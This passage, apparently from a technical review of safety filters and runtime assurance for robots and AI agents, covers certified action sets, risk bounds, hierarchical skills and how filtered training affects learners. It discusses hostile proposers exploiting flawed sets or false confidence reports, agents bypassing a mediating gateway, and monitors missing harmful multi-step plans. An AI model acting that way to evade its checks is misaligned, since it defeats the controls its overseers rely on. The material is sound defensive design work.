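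The region has to cover all the measurements at once. Wan and colleagues warn against combining separate 95% intervals and calling the result a 95% region. With 13 independent measurements, all the intervals are correct only 51% of the time. To get 95% overall without assuming independence, the designers would have to widen each interval from ±1.96 to about ±2.89 standard deviations.

For the ten corridors, this correction is about as strict as dividing the permitted error by ten, because each corridor has its own sensor. The set is more useful when the danger depends on a few measurements but the proposer has thousands of possible actions. A barrier filter with the exact state and a correct model already works this way, because its inequality defines a set of allowed commands.

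### The theorem and its proof

Wan and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the highest probability with which any proposer can get an unviable action executed equals the probability that the certified set contains such an action.

The chance that the executor carries out an unviable proposal can't be higher than the chance that the set contains one, because the executor carries out only proposals in the set.

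No smaller limit could hold for every proposer. A proposer with complete information about the true state, the sensor noise so far and the certified set could choose an unviable action whenever the set contains one. Every flawed set would then lead to an unviable action.

By this half of the theorem, a filter keeps the probability of executing an unviable proposal below a chosen level for every proposer if and only if it keeps the probability of a flawed set below that level. In the hospital, each sensor is wrong only 5% of the time, but the set of corridors admitted by the ten sensors contains a wet one 40% of the time, so the guarantee for every proposer can be no better than 40%.

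The other half of the theorem covers a whole run and needs a design-time certificate. This is the designers' proof that the machine never breaks the specification as long as every executed proposal is viable and the fallback takes over when the filter rejects one. Let η be the highest probability, under any proposer, that the certificate fails to hold. If it holds and no certified set is flawed, the run is safe. A violation therefore requires at least one failure, and the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

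P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

Here ᾱₜ is the limit on the probability of a flawed set at step t, and T is the number of steps. Small risks can add up. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, so a limit of one in a million per decision allows a total risk of 3.6%, plus η.

Wan and colleagues give another version that separates errors in estimating the state from errors in computing the set:

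P(violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the estimated region misses the true state at any point in the run, and εₜ is the limit on the probability that the filter then admits an action that isn't viable throughout the region. If the filter uses a correct deterministic calculation for this step, every εₜ is zero. For example, if the estimates hold for the whole hour with 99% probability and η is 0.1%, the total risk is at most 1.1%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state and making the admission step deterministic.

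The bound contains no term for the proposer, so it still holds if someone replaces the proposer halfway through the run. A poor proposer makes the fallback take over more often and may never finish the task, but it doesn't raise the limit on violations.

This half of the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for safety, because an unviable action doesn't always cause an accident. If the filter let the cart continue past the handover distance, for example, the proposer might still brake hard enough, or someone might move the obstacle. A system can stay safe without meeting this condition, but its safety may then depend on how the proposer behaves.

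The risk figures also have to hold for every proposer. An error rate measured with one proposer may understate the rate for another that takes the machine into states where its sensors work less well. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes a related point about agents that use software tools. Once a filter blocks an action, the agent may propose different actions, so data from runs without a filter may not show how safe or useful the filtered system will be.

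### How the conditions can fail

The theorem requires that the proposer can reach the actuators only through the filter. If the proposer bypasses the filter with probability p, the probability that the machine executes an unviable action is at least p times the rate at which the proposer chooses such actions. For a hostile proposer that rate could be 100%, so even a 1% chance of a bypass would exceed most safety budgets.

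A bypass also undermines the information that the filter relies on. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for AI agents that make payments, send documents and book services. Before each action, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action. The guarantee covers hostile agents as long as they can act only through the Airlock.

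Suppose the contract sets a budget of €2,000 and the Airlock's ledger shows €1,900 committed. If the agent has its own access to the account and pays €300 directly, spending rises to €2,200. If the ledger doesn't record the payment, later proofs start from a false figure. If it does, the Airlock's model was wrong because it didn't allow for the change. Adding every possible direct payment to the model wouldn't help, because the agent could then never prove that an action would keep spending within the budget, and the Airlock would have to refuse everything.

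Ciliberto and colleagues therefore isolate the agent, for example in a sandbox without payment credentials or general network access. They note that an agent can still have direct access to a service if the model covers every action the agent could take there and none of those actions could break the contract.

Security engineers call the no-bypass condition complete mediation, and it can be hard to achieve in ordinary software. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, withdraws an earlier claim that the gateway covered all 123 routes from agent to system. A new count found 59 routes, 43 of them covered. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes an audit of the tools, subprocesses and file stores an agent could reach, which found 11 bypasses, all on routes that the designers then excluded from the no-bypass claim. Only 110 of 250 safety requirements qualified for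 blocking in advance. For the other 140, the agent worked in isolation and the system checked the results before they took effect.

Monitoring normal operation can't rule out a bypass. As *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out, if an agent can cause harm by an unobserved route, the logs may look the same whether or not it does. Designers therefore have to examine how the system is built.

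The theorem also assumes a single filter. If a machine has several filters on separate channels, what one filter can infer may depend on what the others would do, and Wan and colleagues say the risk calculation would have to be redone.

The design-time certificate can fail even when the filter applies its rule correctly. Suppose the cart's designers proved that it can brake at 2 m/s², but its brakes have worn and now provide only 1 m/s². At 4 m/s and 4.6075 metres from the wall, the filter still allows a burst of acceleration. When the fallback takes over, the cart is 4.2025 metres from the wall and moving at 4.1 m/s. It needs 8.4 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.9 m/s. The certificate also has to cover every state the filter allows. Showing that the fallback worked from the states one proposer reached isn't enough, because another proposer may reach different ones.

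The filter also must not relax its check based on what the proposer reports about itself. Wan and colleagues give the example of waiving certification when the proposer reports high confidence. A hostile proposer would report maximum confidence every time, so the waiver would let any action through. An honest but overconfident proposer could cause the same problem.

The filter can still use information from the proposer if a false report can't make the check less strict. For example, it might keep only the certified actions that the proposer suggested, since this can remove actions from the certified set but never add any. In the system of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent writes the proofs, but the Airlock sets what they have to prove and checks each one. OSGuard takes a more cautious approach to some of its test actions, which a model proposed for a task it had invented. OSGuard withholds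 the model's description of that task, so the filter has to judge the actions against the user's original request.

Some contracts also depend on judgements that can be wrong, such as whether a hotel is good enough. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, both parties choose a model to rate hotels, and the system records each rating. An agent that wants to book a hotel rated 5 out of 10 therefore can't get a better rating by asking again with the same evidence. It could still go through many hotels until the model overrated one, and the contract would treat that rating as correct.

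### When two situations look alike

A filter can certify only what its observations support. Suppose the hospital robot comes to a doorway that is either open or closed by a glass door. Driving on is viable only if the doorway is open. The robot's camera system reports "clear" 90% of the time when the doorway is open and 60% of the time when it is closed.

The total-variation distance, δ, measures how different two such situations look. It is the largest possible difference between an event's probability in one situation and its probability in the other. It is 0 if the observations follow the same distribution in both situations and 1 if an observer can always tell the situations apart. Here, δ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

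Let α be the filter's false-admission risk, meaning the probability that it lets the robot drive on when the door is closed, and let β be the probability that it refuses when the doorway is open. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The filter admits the action with probability at most α when the door is closed. Opening the door can change the probability of any decision based on the observations by at most δ, so the filter admits the action with probability at most α + δ when the door is open. That probability is 1 − β by definition, so 1 − β can't be greater than α + δ.

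For this robot, α and β must add up to at least 0.7. If the filter admits the action whenever the camera reports "clear", α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, which add up to exactly 0.7. If the hospital will accept a false-admission risk (α) of only 5%, the robot must refuse at least 65% of open doorways. With this camera, even the best available rule refuses 92.5% of them, because it accepts only one "clear" report in twelve, chosen at random.

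Better observations can reduce both false admissions and refusals. In *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with Gaussian measurement noise, keeping both rates at 5% requires the two situations to produce average readings 3.29 standard deviations apart. This corresponds to a δ of 0.9, so the three terms add up to exactly 1. If a distance sensor has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the situations must differ by about 33 centimetres. Averaging four independent readings halves this to about 16 centimetres. But if the sensor can't detect glass at all, taking more readings doesn't help.

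The same paper shows that telling two particular situations apart may not be enough to certify an action. Suppose a lift can safely carry two boxes only if their total weight is below a limit, and a scale weighs only the left one. The scale can distinguish two light boxes from two heavy ones, but it can't show that the total is below the limit, because the right box could weigh anything.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to handle situations that the filter can't tell apart:

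- **Rule out the dangerous situation in advance.** The hospital could remove the glass door or fix it open, and the designers could then leave the closed door out of the states the filter has to consider.
- **Choose an action that is safe in both situations.** The robot could move forward so slowly that touching the glass would do no harm.
- **Use the fallback.** The robot could stop and wait for someone to help.

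These are the options when the filter must account for every situation it can't rule out. A hospital that deliberately accepts some risk has other options. In either case, a more capable proposer doesn't remove the limit, because the filter still decides from the same observations.

### Only what the model and specification cover

The theorem applies to any proposer, however capable. Like any proof, it holds only for its model and specification, which together define which actions are viable. If a robot can cause harm in a way the model doesn't describe, the filter may certify the action that causes it.

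The specification can leave out a harm even when the model is accurate, so the cleaner that pushed open the child gate could meet every condition of the theorem.

Ciliberto and colleagues make these assumptions explicit. Their guarantee about the real world holds only if the system's records remain a valid description of that world and meeting the contract is enough to provide the protection the parties specified. No proof about the contract can establish whether they specified the right protection. In one of the paper's examples, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could prove that every booking meets the contract and still arrange a trip that nobody can take.

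## What changes when the proposer chooses goals instead of single actions?

When a proposer picks an action ten times a second, the filter has to check every one. If the proposer picked an errand every five minutes, such as "take the linen to ward 3", the filter would check only twelve proposals an hour. But each approval would cover 3,000 actions that a lower level chooses later. Whether the errand is safe would then depend on how the lower level carries it out and the state it leaves the robot in.

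### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reusable skills a formal definition and called them options. An option consists of:

- a start set I, which contains the states in which the option may begin
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action while the option runs
- a stopping condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends when it reaches state s.

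One of their examples is a skill for docking with a battery charger. Its start set is the states in which the robot can see the charger, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The designers therefore need a docking policy only for states in which the charger is visible. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

A high-level policy picks an option whose start set contains the current state, lets it run until it stops, and then picks another. Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can take different lengths of time. Standard learning methods carry over with small changes. In Q-learning, for example, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return it will get if it starts option o in state s and chooses well afterwards. When the option stops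 in state s′ after k steps, having collected a discounted reward r, the learner makes the update

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)],

where α is now the learning rate and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. Suppose "clean the landing" takes the vacuum cleaner 10 steps, collects a reward of 5, and ends where the best next skill is worth 20. With γ = 0.99, the term r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) is 5 + 0.904 × 20 = 23.1. If the old estimate was 15 and α is 0.1, the new one is 15.8.

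Planning with options can be much faster than planning with single moves. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms, with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of calculation with options gave accurate values for the whole grid, while two rounds with single moves gave them only for cells within two cells of the goal. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not reach it. A fixed set of skills gives engineers less to verify but rules out some tasks.

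The update contains the option's start, end, duration and total reward, but nothing about the route. A filter that uses only this information can't detect whether the robot passed too close to someone on the way.

### Managers that set subgoals

In many hierarchical systems, a manager learns to choose subgoals and a worker learns to choose actions that reach them. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called ITES, in which the manager sets a new subgoal g every k steps. The worker's reward, −‖φ(s) − g‖, increases as it gets closer to the subgoal, where φ(s) is the part of the state that subgoals refer to, such as the robot's position. The manager's reward is the reward from the outside task over those k steps.

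To make the subgoals safe, the researchers trained a cost model, a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe, and rewarded the manager for subgoals that the model rated as safe. This wasn't enough, because the model rated only the destination. The manager could still learn to set subgoals in safe regions that the worker couldn't reach directly, such as behind an obstacle, so the worker had to find a long way round.

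They therefore added a second network, which estimates the total safety cost from the current state to the end of the episode if the manager chooses a given subgoal. When this estimate Q_c exceeds the permitted cost d, the training procedure increases the weight λ of a penalty on the manager:

λ ← max(0, λ + Q_c − d).

Training also uses a learned world model to predict a few steps ahead and penalizes the worker if the predicted state looks unsafe.

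The researchers tested ITES on a simulated walking robot in a C-shaped maze, where each step too close to a wall added one penalty point and the limit was 25 points per episode. The robot reached the goal in 88% of trials and averaged 15.2 points. Three of the methods without a manager also stayed under the limit but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stood still. In a harder W-shaped maze, ITES succeeded 35% of the time, with 183 points against a limit of 200. Without the worker's safety training, penalties varied more from run to run, because the robot could break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

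These results show that safety training at both levels helps, but they don't guarantee safety, because the specification permits a certain number of unsafe steps and every safety estimate comes from a neural network.

### What has to hold for a chain of skills

Suppose engineers have proved that each of a robot's skills is safe if it begins in its start set. This proof doesn't cover two skills in a row, because the first may stop in a state where the second can't safely begin. In the definition of Sutton and colleagues, the agent then skips the second skill. Skipping works for a learner, but a robot halfway into a lift with no next skill still needs a safe way out.

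A proof for the whole chain needs an invariant, which is a property J that is true at the start and that every skill preserves. The first skill must begin in its start set with J true. Engineers then have to prove the following for each skill in the chain:

- If the skill begins in its start set with J true, it eventually stops and never breaks the specification while it runs.
- J is true in every state in which the skill can stop.
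- Every state in which the skill can stop lies in the start set of the next skill.

Each skill then ends in a state that the next skill's proof covers, so a chain of any length is safe. A good choice for J is that the robot is in the recoverable set, because the fallback can then still take over if the chain stops early, for example when the filter rejects the next skill.

All the skills must preserve the same invariant. Suppose one skill always leaves enough battery to get home but may unfold the robot's arm, while another never unfolds the arm but may drain the battery. Each preserves a useful property, but after both have run, the robot could end up with a flat battery and its arm stretched across a corridor.

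*ToolGate* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that call software tools. Each tool has a contract specifying what must be true before the call and what will be true afterwards. If every contract is sound and the first state satisfies the shared invariant, then every later state does too, by induction over the calls.

Interruptions make the proof harder. Sutton and colleagues let an agent abandon an option partway when switching to another has a higher estimated value, which can improve performance. But the robot can then stop in states the option would normally only pass through, so the engineers also have to check those as possible end states.

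### A robot that runs out of battery

Suppose each of a robot's skills uses up to 30% of its battery, and the trip home needs 25% from wherever the robot is. One filter allows a skill if at least 30% is left when it starts. Another allows it only if at least 25% is sure to remain afterwards. If every skill uses the full 30%, they decide as follows:

| Charge before the skill | Charge after it | Filter requiring 30% at the start | Filter requiring 25% afterwards |
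|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | allows | allows |
| 70% | 40% | allows | allows |
| 40% | 10% | allows | refuses |

With the first filter, the robot completes three skills and is stranded at 10% charge. It had enough charge to finish each skill, and after each of the first two it had enough to start the next, but the filter did not preserve the invariant that the robot can still get home. The second filter preserves it by raising the charge required to start a skill from 30% to 55%. It blocks the third skill at 40%, and the robot gets home with 15% left.

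The second filter can allow the robot more than two skills. If the first two use only 20% each, the robot has 60% left for a third skill.

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) distinguish cumulative constraints, which limit a total over many steps, from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. Their example of a cumulative constraint is that an electric car must reach a charging station or home before its battery runs out. A filter can enforce a cumulative constraint one skill at a time if the state includes the remaining budget and the filter reserves enough of it for the fallback.

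*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies a similar problem in simulation. A car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget, while a faulty planner gave commands that could ruin the mission without causing a collision. A Simplex filter that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no filter. A monitor that checked the current state of the mission detected some faults, but often too late to help, and success stayed at 44%. A filter that predicted whether the mission would still be feasible several steps later raised the success rate to 73%. In a smaller trial with a learned driving policy as the proposer, this filter raised success from 28% to 75%.

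Extending the filter's lookahead from one step to four raised the share of missions the car completed from 52% to 72% and cut the fallback's interventions from about 17 per run to about five. In all 30 runs that failed under the main version of the filter, the filter detected a problem and the fallback took over, but the fallback couldn't recover. It slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which is enough only in some situations. The filter didn't check in advance that the car was in one of them.

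### Guarantees for learned skills

The chain conditions are harder to prove when the skills are neural networks. One approach is to keep the learned skills but compute the controller above them. In *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) translated a logical description of a task into an automaton, a set of stages with conditions for moving between them, and used it as the high-level controller. The automaton could enforce the order of the stages, but it did not bound how often a learned skill would fail within one.

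Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) try to provide such a bound in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their agent crosses a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. Reinforcement learning produces a policy for leaving a room by each exit and a small model of how the agent behaves under that policy. An algorithm uses these models to estimate the chance of crossing each room safely, multiplies the chances along a route, and computes a planner that chooses the exits. A long route can be unsafe even when the policy for each room works well. If the agent crosses each room safely 90% of the time, it gets through twelve rooms only 28% of the time.

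Delgrange and colleagues prove that the planner needs some memory, because the exits the agent can reach safely may depend on which door it entered through. Remembering the previous room is enough. In the terms used above, two ways of entering the same room can fall in the start sets of different skills.

Their guarantee also depends on where the agent starts during training. Each policy learns in a separate room, from starting positions the designers choose, but in use the planner's choices determine how the agent enters. The error bound requires the training positions to cover those where the agent will arrive in use. It also includes a factor for differences in how often each position occurs in training and in use. This factor is the largest ratio between the two frequencies, raised to the power of the number of states. For a ratio of 1.1 and 1,000 states, it is more than 10⁴¹.

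Even without this factor, the bound gives no information about the agent in their experiments. The room models' measured errors were between 0.48 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula divides them by 1 − γ, which was 0.01. The result is at least 48, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The measured success rates are more informative. With nine rooms, the agent reached its goal in 55% of runs when one contact with an adversary ended the run, and in 70% when it had three lives. It succeeded in 57% of runs with 25 rooms and five lives, but in only 2.7% with 49 rooms and seven lives. All these runs used the same four policies, which were trained in the nine-room grid. An ordinary learner without a planner couldn't find a route to the goal even with nine rooms. The split therefore made a hard task possible and allowed the policies to be reused in a moderately larger grid,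 but it didn't provide a useful safety guarantee.

Later work has tackled parts of the problem. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) first certify a cautious set of states from which a learned policy can probably reach its goal safely, then enlarge the set during operation where it was too strict. The system uses either the learned policy or a model-based controller, depending on the state. It improved success rates in simulated drone races. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) works directly with skills and defines failure as a set of states that no available skill can leave. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that when an agent must keep its chance of entering a dangerous state low, the plan most likely to reach its target may depend on its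 history as well as its current state. A planner that considers only the current state can therefore miss the best plan even with a perfect model.

### Simplex across several levels

A hierarchy needs agreement between its levels as well as between successive skills. A planner can set a subgoal only if the controller below can reach it safely, which the controller can guarantee only within certain limits on speed, load or time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes writing these guarantees as contracts for language-model agents, in which each layer guarantees certain behaviour as long as its assumptions about the other layers hold. When a lower layer can't carry out a plan safely, it reports this upwards so that the system can replan. Changing the safety limits while a plan is running remains an open problem. *Robotics-Inspired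 Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that designers of systems built on large general-purpose models rarely state such assumptions.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system that applies the Simplex pattern across a hierarchy of agents. Their company, MSBAI, built it for work such as aircraft simulation and satellite tracking. Planning agents forecast and set long-range plans, action agents turn the plans into specific decisions, and navigation agents operate the software or machine. A rules engine serves as the filter, checking every consequential action against hard limits. If an action fails, the engine can block it, call a fallback or refer the matter to a person. A validated physics solver or another established algorithm makes the final decision.

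Most of GURU's agents are specialised models or ordinary programs. Language models translate people's requests into a structured format and help people review evidence, but make no consequential decisions. In an earlier version, switching off the symbolic rules reduced one measure of simulation grid quality from 98% to 85%. This shows that the rules improve the system's work, but the experiment didn't test whether they would stop a harmful plan.

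Language models have a larger role in many robots. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a high-level planner turns a spoken or written goal into a sequence of skills, such as "navigate", "open" and "pick", and specialised controllers carry them out within limits on force and movement. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) divides the planning among three layers of language-model agents. The top layer interprets the instruction, the middle divides the work among types of robot, and the bottom writes a formal planning problem for each robot. Limits on force and movement can keep such a robot from hitting someone, but they don't establish that the goal was good.

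### When every step is permitted but the goal is harmful

Suppose a cleaning robot is allowed to mop a bathroom with bleach or with an ammonia-based cleaner. Either is acceptable alone, but together they give off toxic gas. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves that a filter can't handle such cases if its only inputs are the current action and a fixed list of permitted actions. When the robot proposes to use the ammonia cleaner, those inputs are the same whether or not bleach is on the floor, so the filter must either allow the toxic combination or refuse a harmless wash.

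A filter that keeps the robot in the recoverable set avoids this defect if its state records the bleach and its specification forbids the gas. It would refuse the ammonia cleaner for the same reason that the better battery filter refuses the third skill. The problem remains when the filter has no record of the relevant history or when nobody has specified the harmful outcome.

*SciTrace* (2026) gives examples from AI agents that do scientific research. In one biology task, an agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for antibiotic-resistance genes and asked for a protein-structure prediction. A monitor that judged each request separately approved all three. A check on the whole sequence blocked the third request and redirected the agent to a harmless organism. The sequence check caught 78.8% of the tasks in which the monitor had approved every step but a language model judged the sequence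 unsafe, so the figure depends on that model's judgement.

Checking the whole plan before it starts is one option, but the number of possibilities can be enormous. The checker in *Runtime Authorization* goes through every order in which the steps could run, every partial sequence and every state the plan could reach. It always finishes because the designers have registered a finite set of possibilities in advance. However, ten steps that can run in any order have 3,628,800 orderings, and twenty steps with three possible outcomes each have about 3.5 billion possible histories. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the difficulty also grows with the number of agents, because checking each one separately misses harm that arises from their interaction.

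A checker can often reduce this work by merging histories that lead to the same state. For the battery, only the remaining charge and the distance home matter. But someone still has to know which facts to keep, because a checker that merged all histories ending with a clean floor would lose the record of the bleach.

Whole-plan checks can also refuse useful plans. A plan with three of the battery robot's skills could leave it with 10% charge, so a checker that must guarantee the whole plan is safe would reject it. A filter that measures the charge before each skill would allow all three if the first two together used no more than 45%. But the robot may then have to abandon the plan halfway, which is acceptable if it is carrying linen but not if it has just moved a patient's bed into a corridor.

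Some proposers choose subgoals one at a time instead of producing a whole plan. The manager in ITES chooses its next subgoal only after the worker has acted on the last one, so the filter has to judge each subgoal from the current state and the history. Other systems revise a plan when a filter rejects it. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes filters that reject plans that would leave a precomputed safe set, and others that return an explanation so the planner can try again. If the filter makes statistical errors, each revision is another chance for a harmful plan to get through.

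A check on the whole sequence can still miss a harm if the record lacks a relevant fact. *TRACE* (2026) presents a system for judging entire sequences of agent actions and reports a case in which an agent increased the speed of an assembly line. The tool calls looked legitimate, and the record didn't include the line's maximum safe speed. The system judged the sequence safe, although the change could have injured workers or damaged equipment.

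## How does a learner change when it is trained behind a filter?

The guarantees above hold whether or not the proposer learns. But a proposer trained behind a filter never encounters the accidents the filter prevents, so it may not learn to stop proposing the actions that would cause them. It can become very good at its task and still depend on the filter to do it safely.

### The filtered environment

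*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds a set of failure states to an ordinary Markov decision process and requires the agent to avoid them with probability 1. The states from which this is possible form the largest recoverable set, written Ω*. In a state in Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω*.

A perfect filter φ turns each proposal a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a). It is sound, meaning φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal. It is also as permissive as possible, meaning φ(s, a) = a whenever a is safe.

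In the filtered environment, the agent can propose any action, but the next state and the reward depend on the action that the filter executes:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

In the vacuum cleaner example, the highest safe speed near the stairs is 20 centimetres per second. If the vacuum cleaner proposes 50, the filter slows it to 20 and it receives the reward for moving at 20. Proposing 50 near the stairs is therefore harmless in this environment.

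### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues assume that training starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. They then prove that:

- the agent stays inside Ω* throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses
- an algorithm that provably converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one, if conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold
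- a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy in the original environment, as long as it runs through the same filter.

To see why the returns match, let V(s) be the best expected return from state s. In the filtered environment it satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a ranges over every possible proposal, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions. The filter turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action, and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged, so no safe action is missing. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent could choose only safe actions in the original environment. Both environments give the same equation for V, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution.

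The cleaner can request any speed from 0 to 50, but after filtering it can run only at speeds from 0 to 20. A cleaner that respected the limit without a filter could also choose any speed from 0 to 20.

The result depends on both properties of the filter. If the filter capped the speed at 10, the cleaner could lose reward it could have earned safely, and if the filter let some unsafe actions through, the cleaner could learn to use them. The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the cleaner learns, and many algorithms that train neural networks have no convergence proof that could carry over to training behind a filter.

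### Tests with two kinds of filter

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small robot car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it drove as fast as possible along a circle inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing a wall was a violation.

Standard methods for computing a perfect filter work for up to about six continuous variables, but the car's observations had 40 in one task and 72 in the other. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to provide a fallback policy and estimate how safe each situation was, and used these networks in two filters. The value-based filter relied on the safety estimate. The rollout-based filter, an implicit Simplex filter with a learned fallback, simulated up to 100 steps and required the car to reach a safe stop.

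The proposer behind each filter learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy (the actor) together with a network that estimates the return from each action (the critic). For comparison, the researchers trained an SAC agent without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation. They also trained an agent with constrained policy optimisation, which limits how much the agent is expected to violate the constraints. They ran each method five times with different random seeds.

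The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors, but it had fewer than either method without a filter. Both filters matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the car behind the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most, possibly because it spent less of its training hitting walls.

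Both filters used a learned fallback, so the absence of violations came from checking each proposal by simulation. The tests are less direct evidence on the theorem's claim about returns, because nobody showed that either filter was as permissive as possible. They do show that a filter can be permissive enough for these tasks without being perfect.

### What happens when the filter is removed

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour before its opponent does, or by cutting the opponent off. While the snake moved along a corridor, a probabilistic shield calculated the collision risk of each choice at the next crossing.

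The researchers trained one neural-network agent to concentrate on apples and another to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close. They trained each agent without a shield, with an ordinary shield, and with two "informed" shields that also took 100 points from the agent for every blocked action. One of the informed shields blocked actions with more than a 1% risk, and the other allowed risks of up to 50%.

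Every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. But the researchers also paused training every 10,000 steps and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. In most of these comparisons, the agents that had trained with a shield had more collisions. The strict informed shield clearly reduced collisions for the apple-eating agent, but the penalties worked less well for the agent that took risks. After training, that agent won the following numbers of games out of 1,000:

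| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 |

An ordinary shield blocks a dangerous action before it can earn a negative reward, so the agent's estimate of that action's value may stay high. An informed shield penalizes the agent for actions that might lead to a crash several steps later, but this didn't fully solve the problem. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the danger may be harder to learn from these penalties than from those an unshielded agent receives for the action that causes a crash. They did not test this explanation.

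The theorem applies when the filter stays in place after training, so the results don't contradict it. In a filtered environment, many policies can tie for the best return. One cleaner might propose 20 near the stairs and another might propose 50, but with the filter both would move at 20. Only the first is safe without the filter, and the reward doesn't favour it. In Snake, too, the agents performed almost equally well when they all played with a shield, each winning between 906 and 925 times.

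### Why unsafe proposals persist

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses filters that replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. Such a filter can turn several proposals into the same executed action, which the paper calls action aliasing. For the cleaner, proposals of 21, 30 and 50 all become 20 and earn the same return, so a perfectly accurate critic would give them all the same value. Many algorithms improve a policy by moving its proposals in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. There is no such direction between 20 and 50, so a policy that proposes 50 can stay there.

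The learner still gets some information from the reward. If the cleaner also chooses a steering angle, and the filter changes only its speed, the cleaner can learn to steer well, but it can't learn from the reward how far the speed it chose is above the limit.

Designers can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how each change in the proposal affects the executed action. Aliasing remains a problem, because raising a proposal from 40 to 41 still leaves the executed speed at 20. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible return is the same in both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this design could match or beat the other.

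The filter also limits which states the learner visits. A robot that never gets close to a collision collects no data on how to recover when it does. If the filter is later removed, a small mistake can take the robot into a state it never saw in training, where its next action may be worse.

The combined effect can be severe. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots with SAC behind a control barrier filter, in an arena with four obstacles. When they removed the filter, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision.

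### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

When the filter lowers a proposed speed of 50 to 20, the training data can record either number as the action. If 50 is recorded, the learner finds out what happens when it proposes 50 in the filtered environment. If 20 is recorded, it learns the true effect of driving at 20 but nothing about proposing 50.

Whether to record the learner's proposed action or the filter's action depends partly on the algorithm. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that on-policy algorithms have to record the proposed action, because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other sources, so they can also treat the filter as an expert and record the action it chose.

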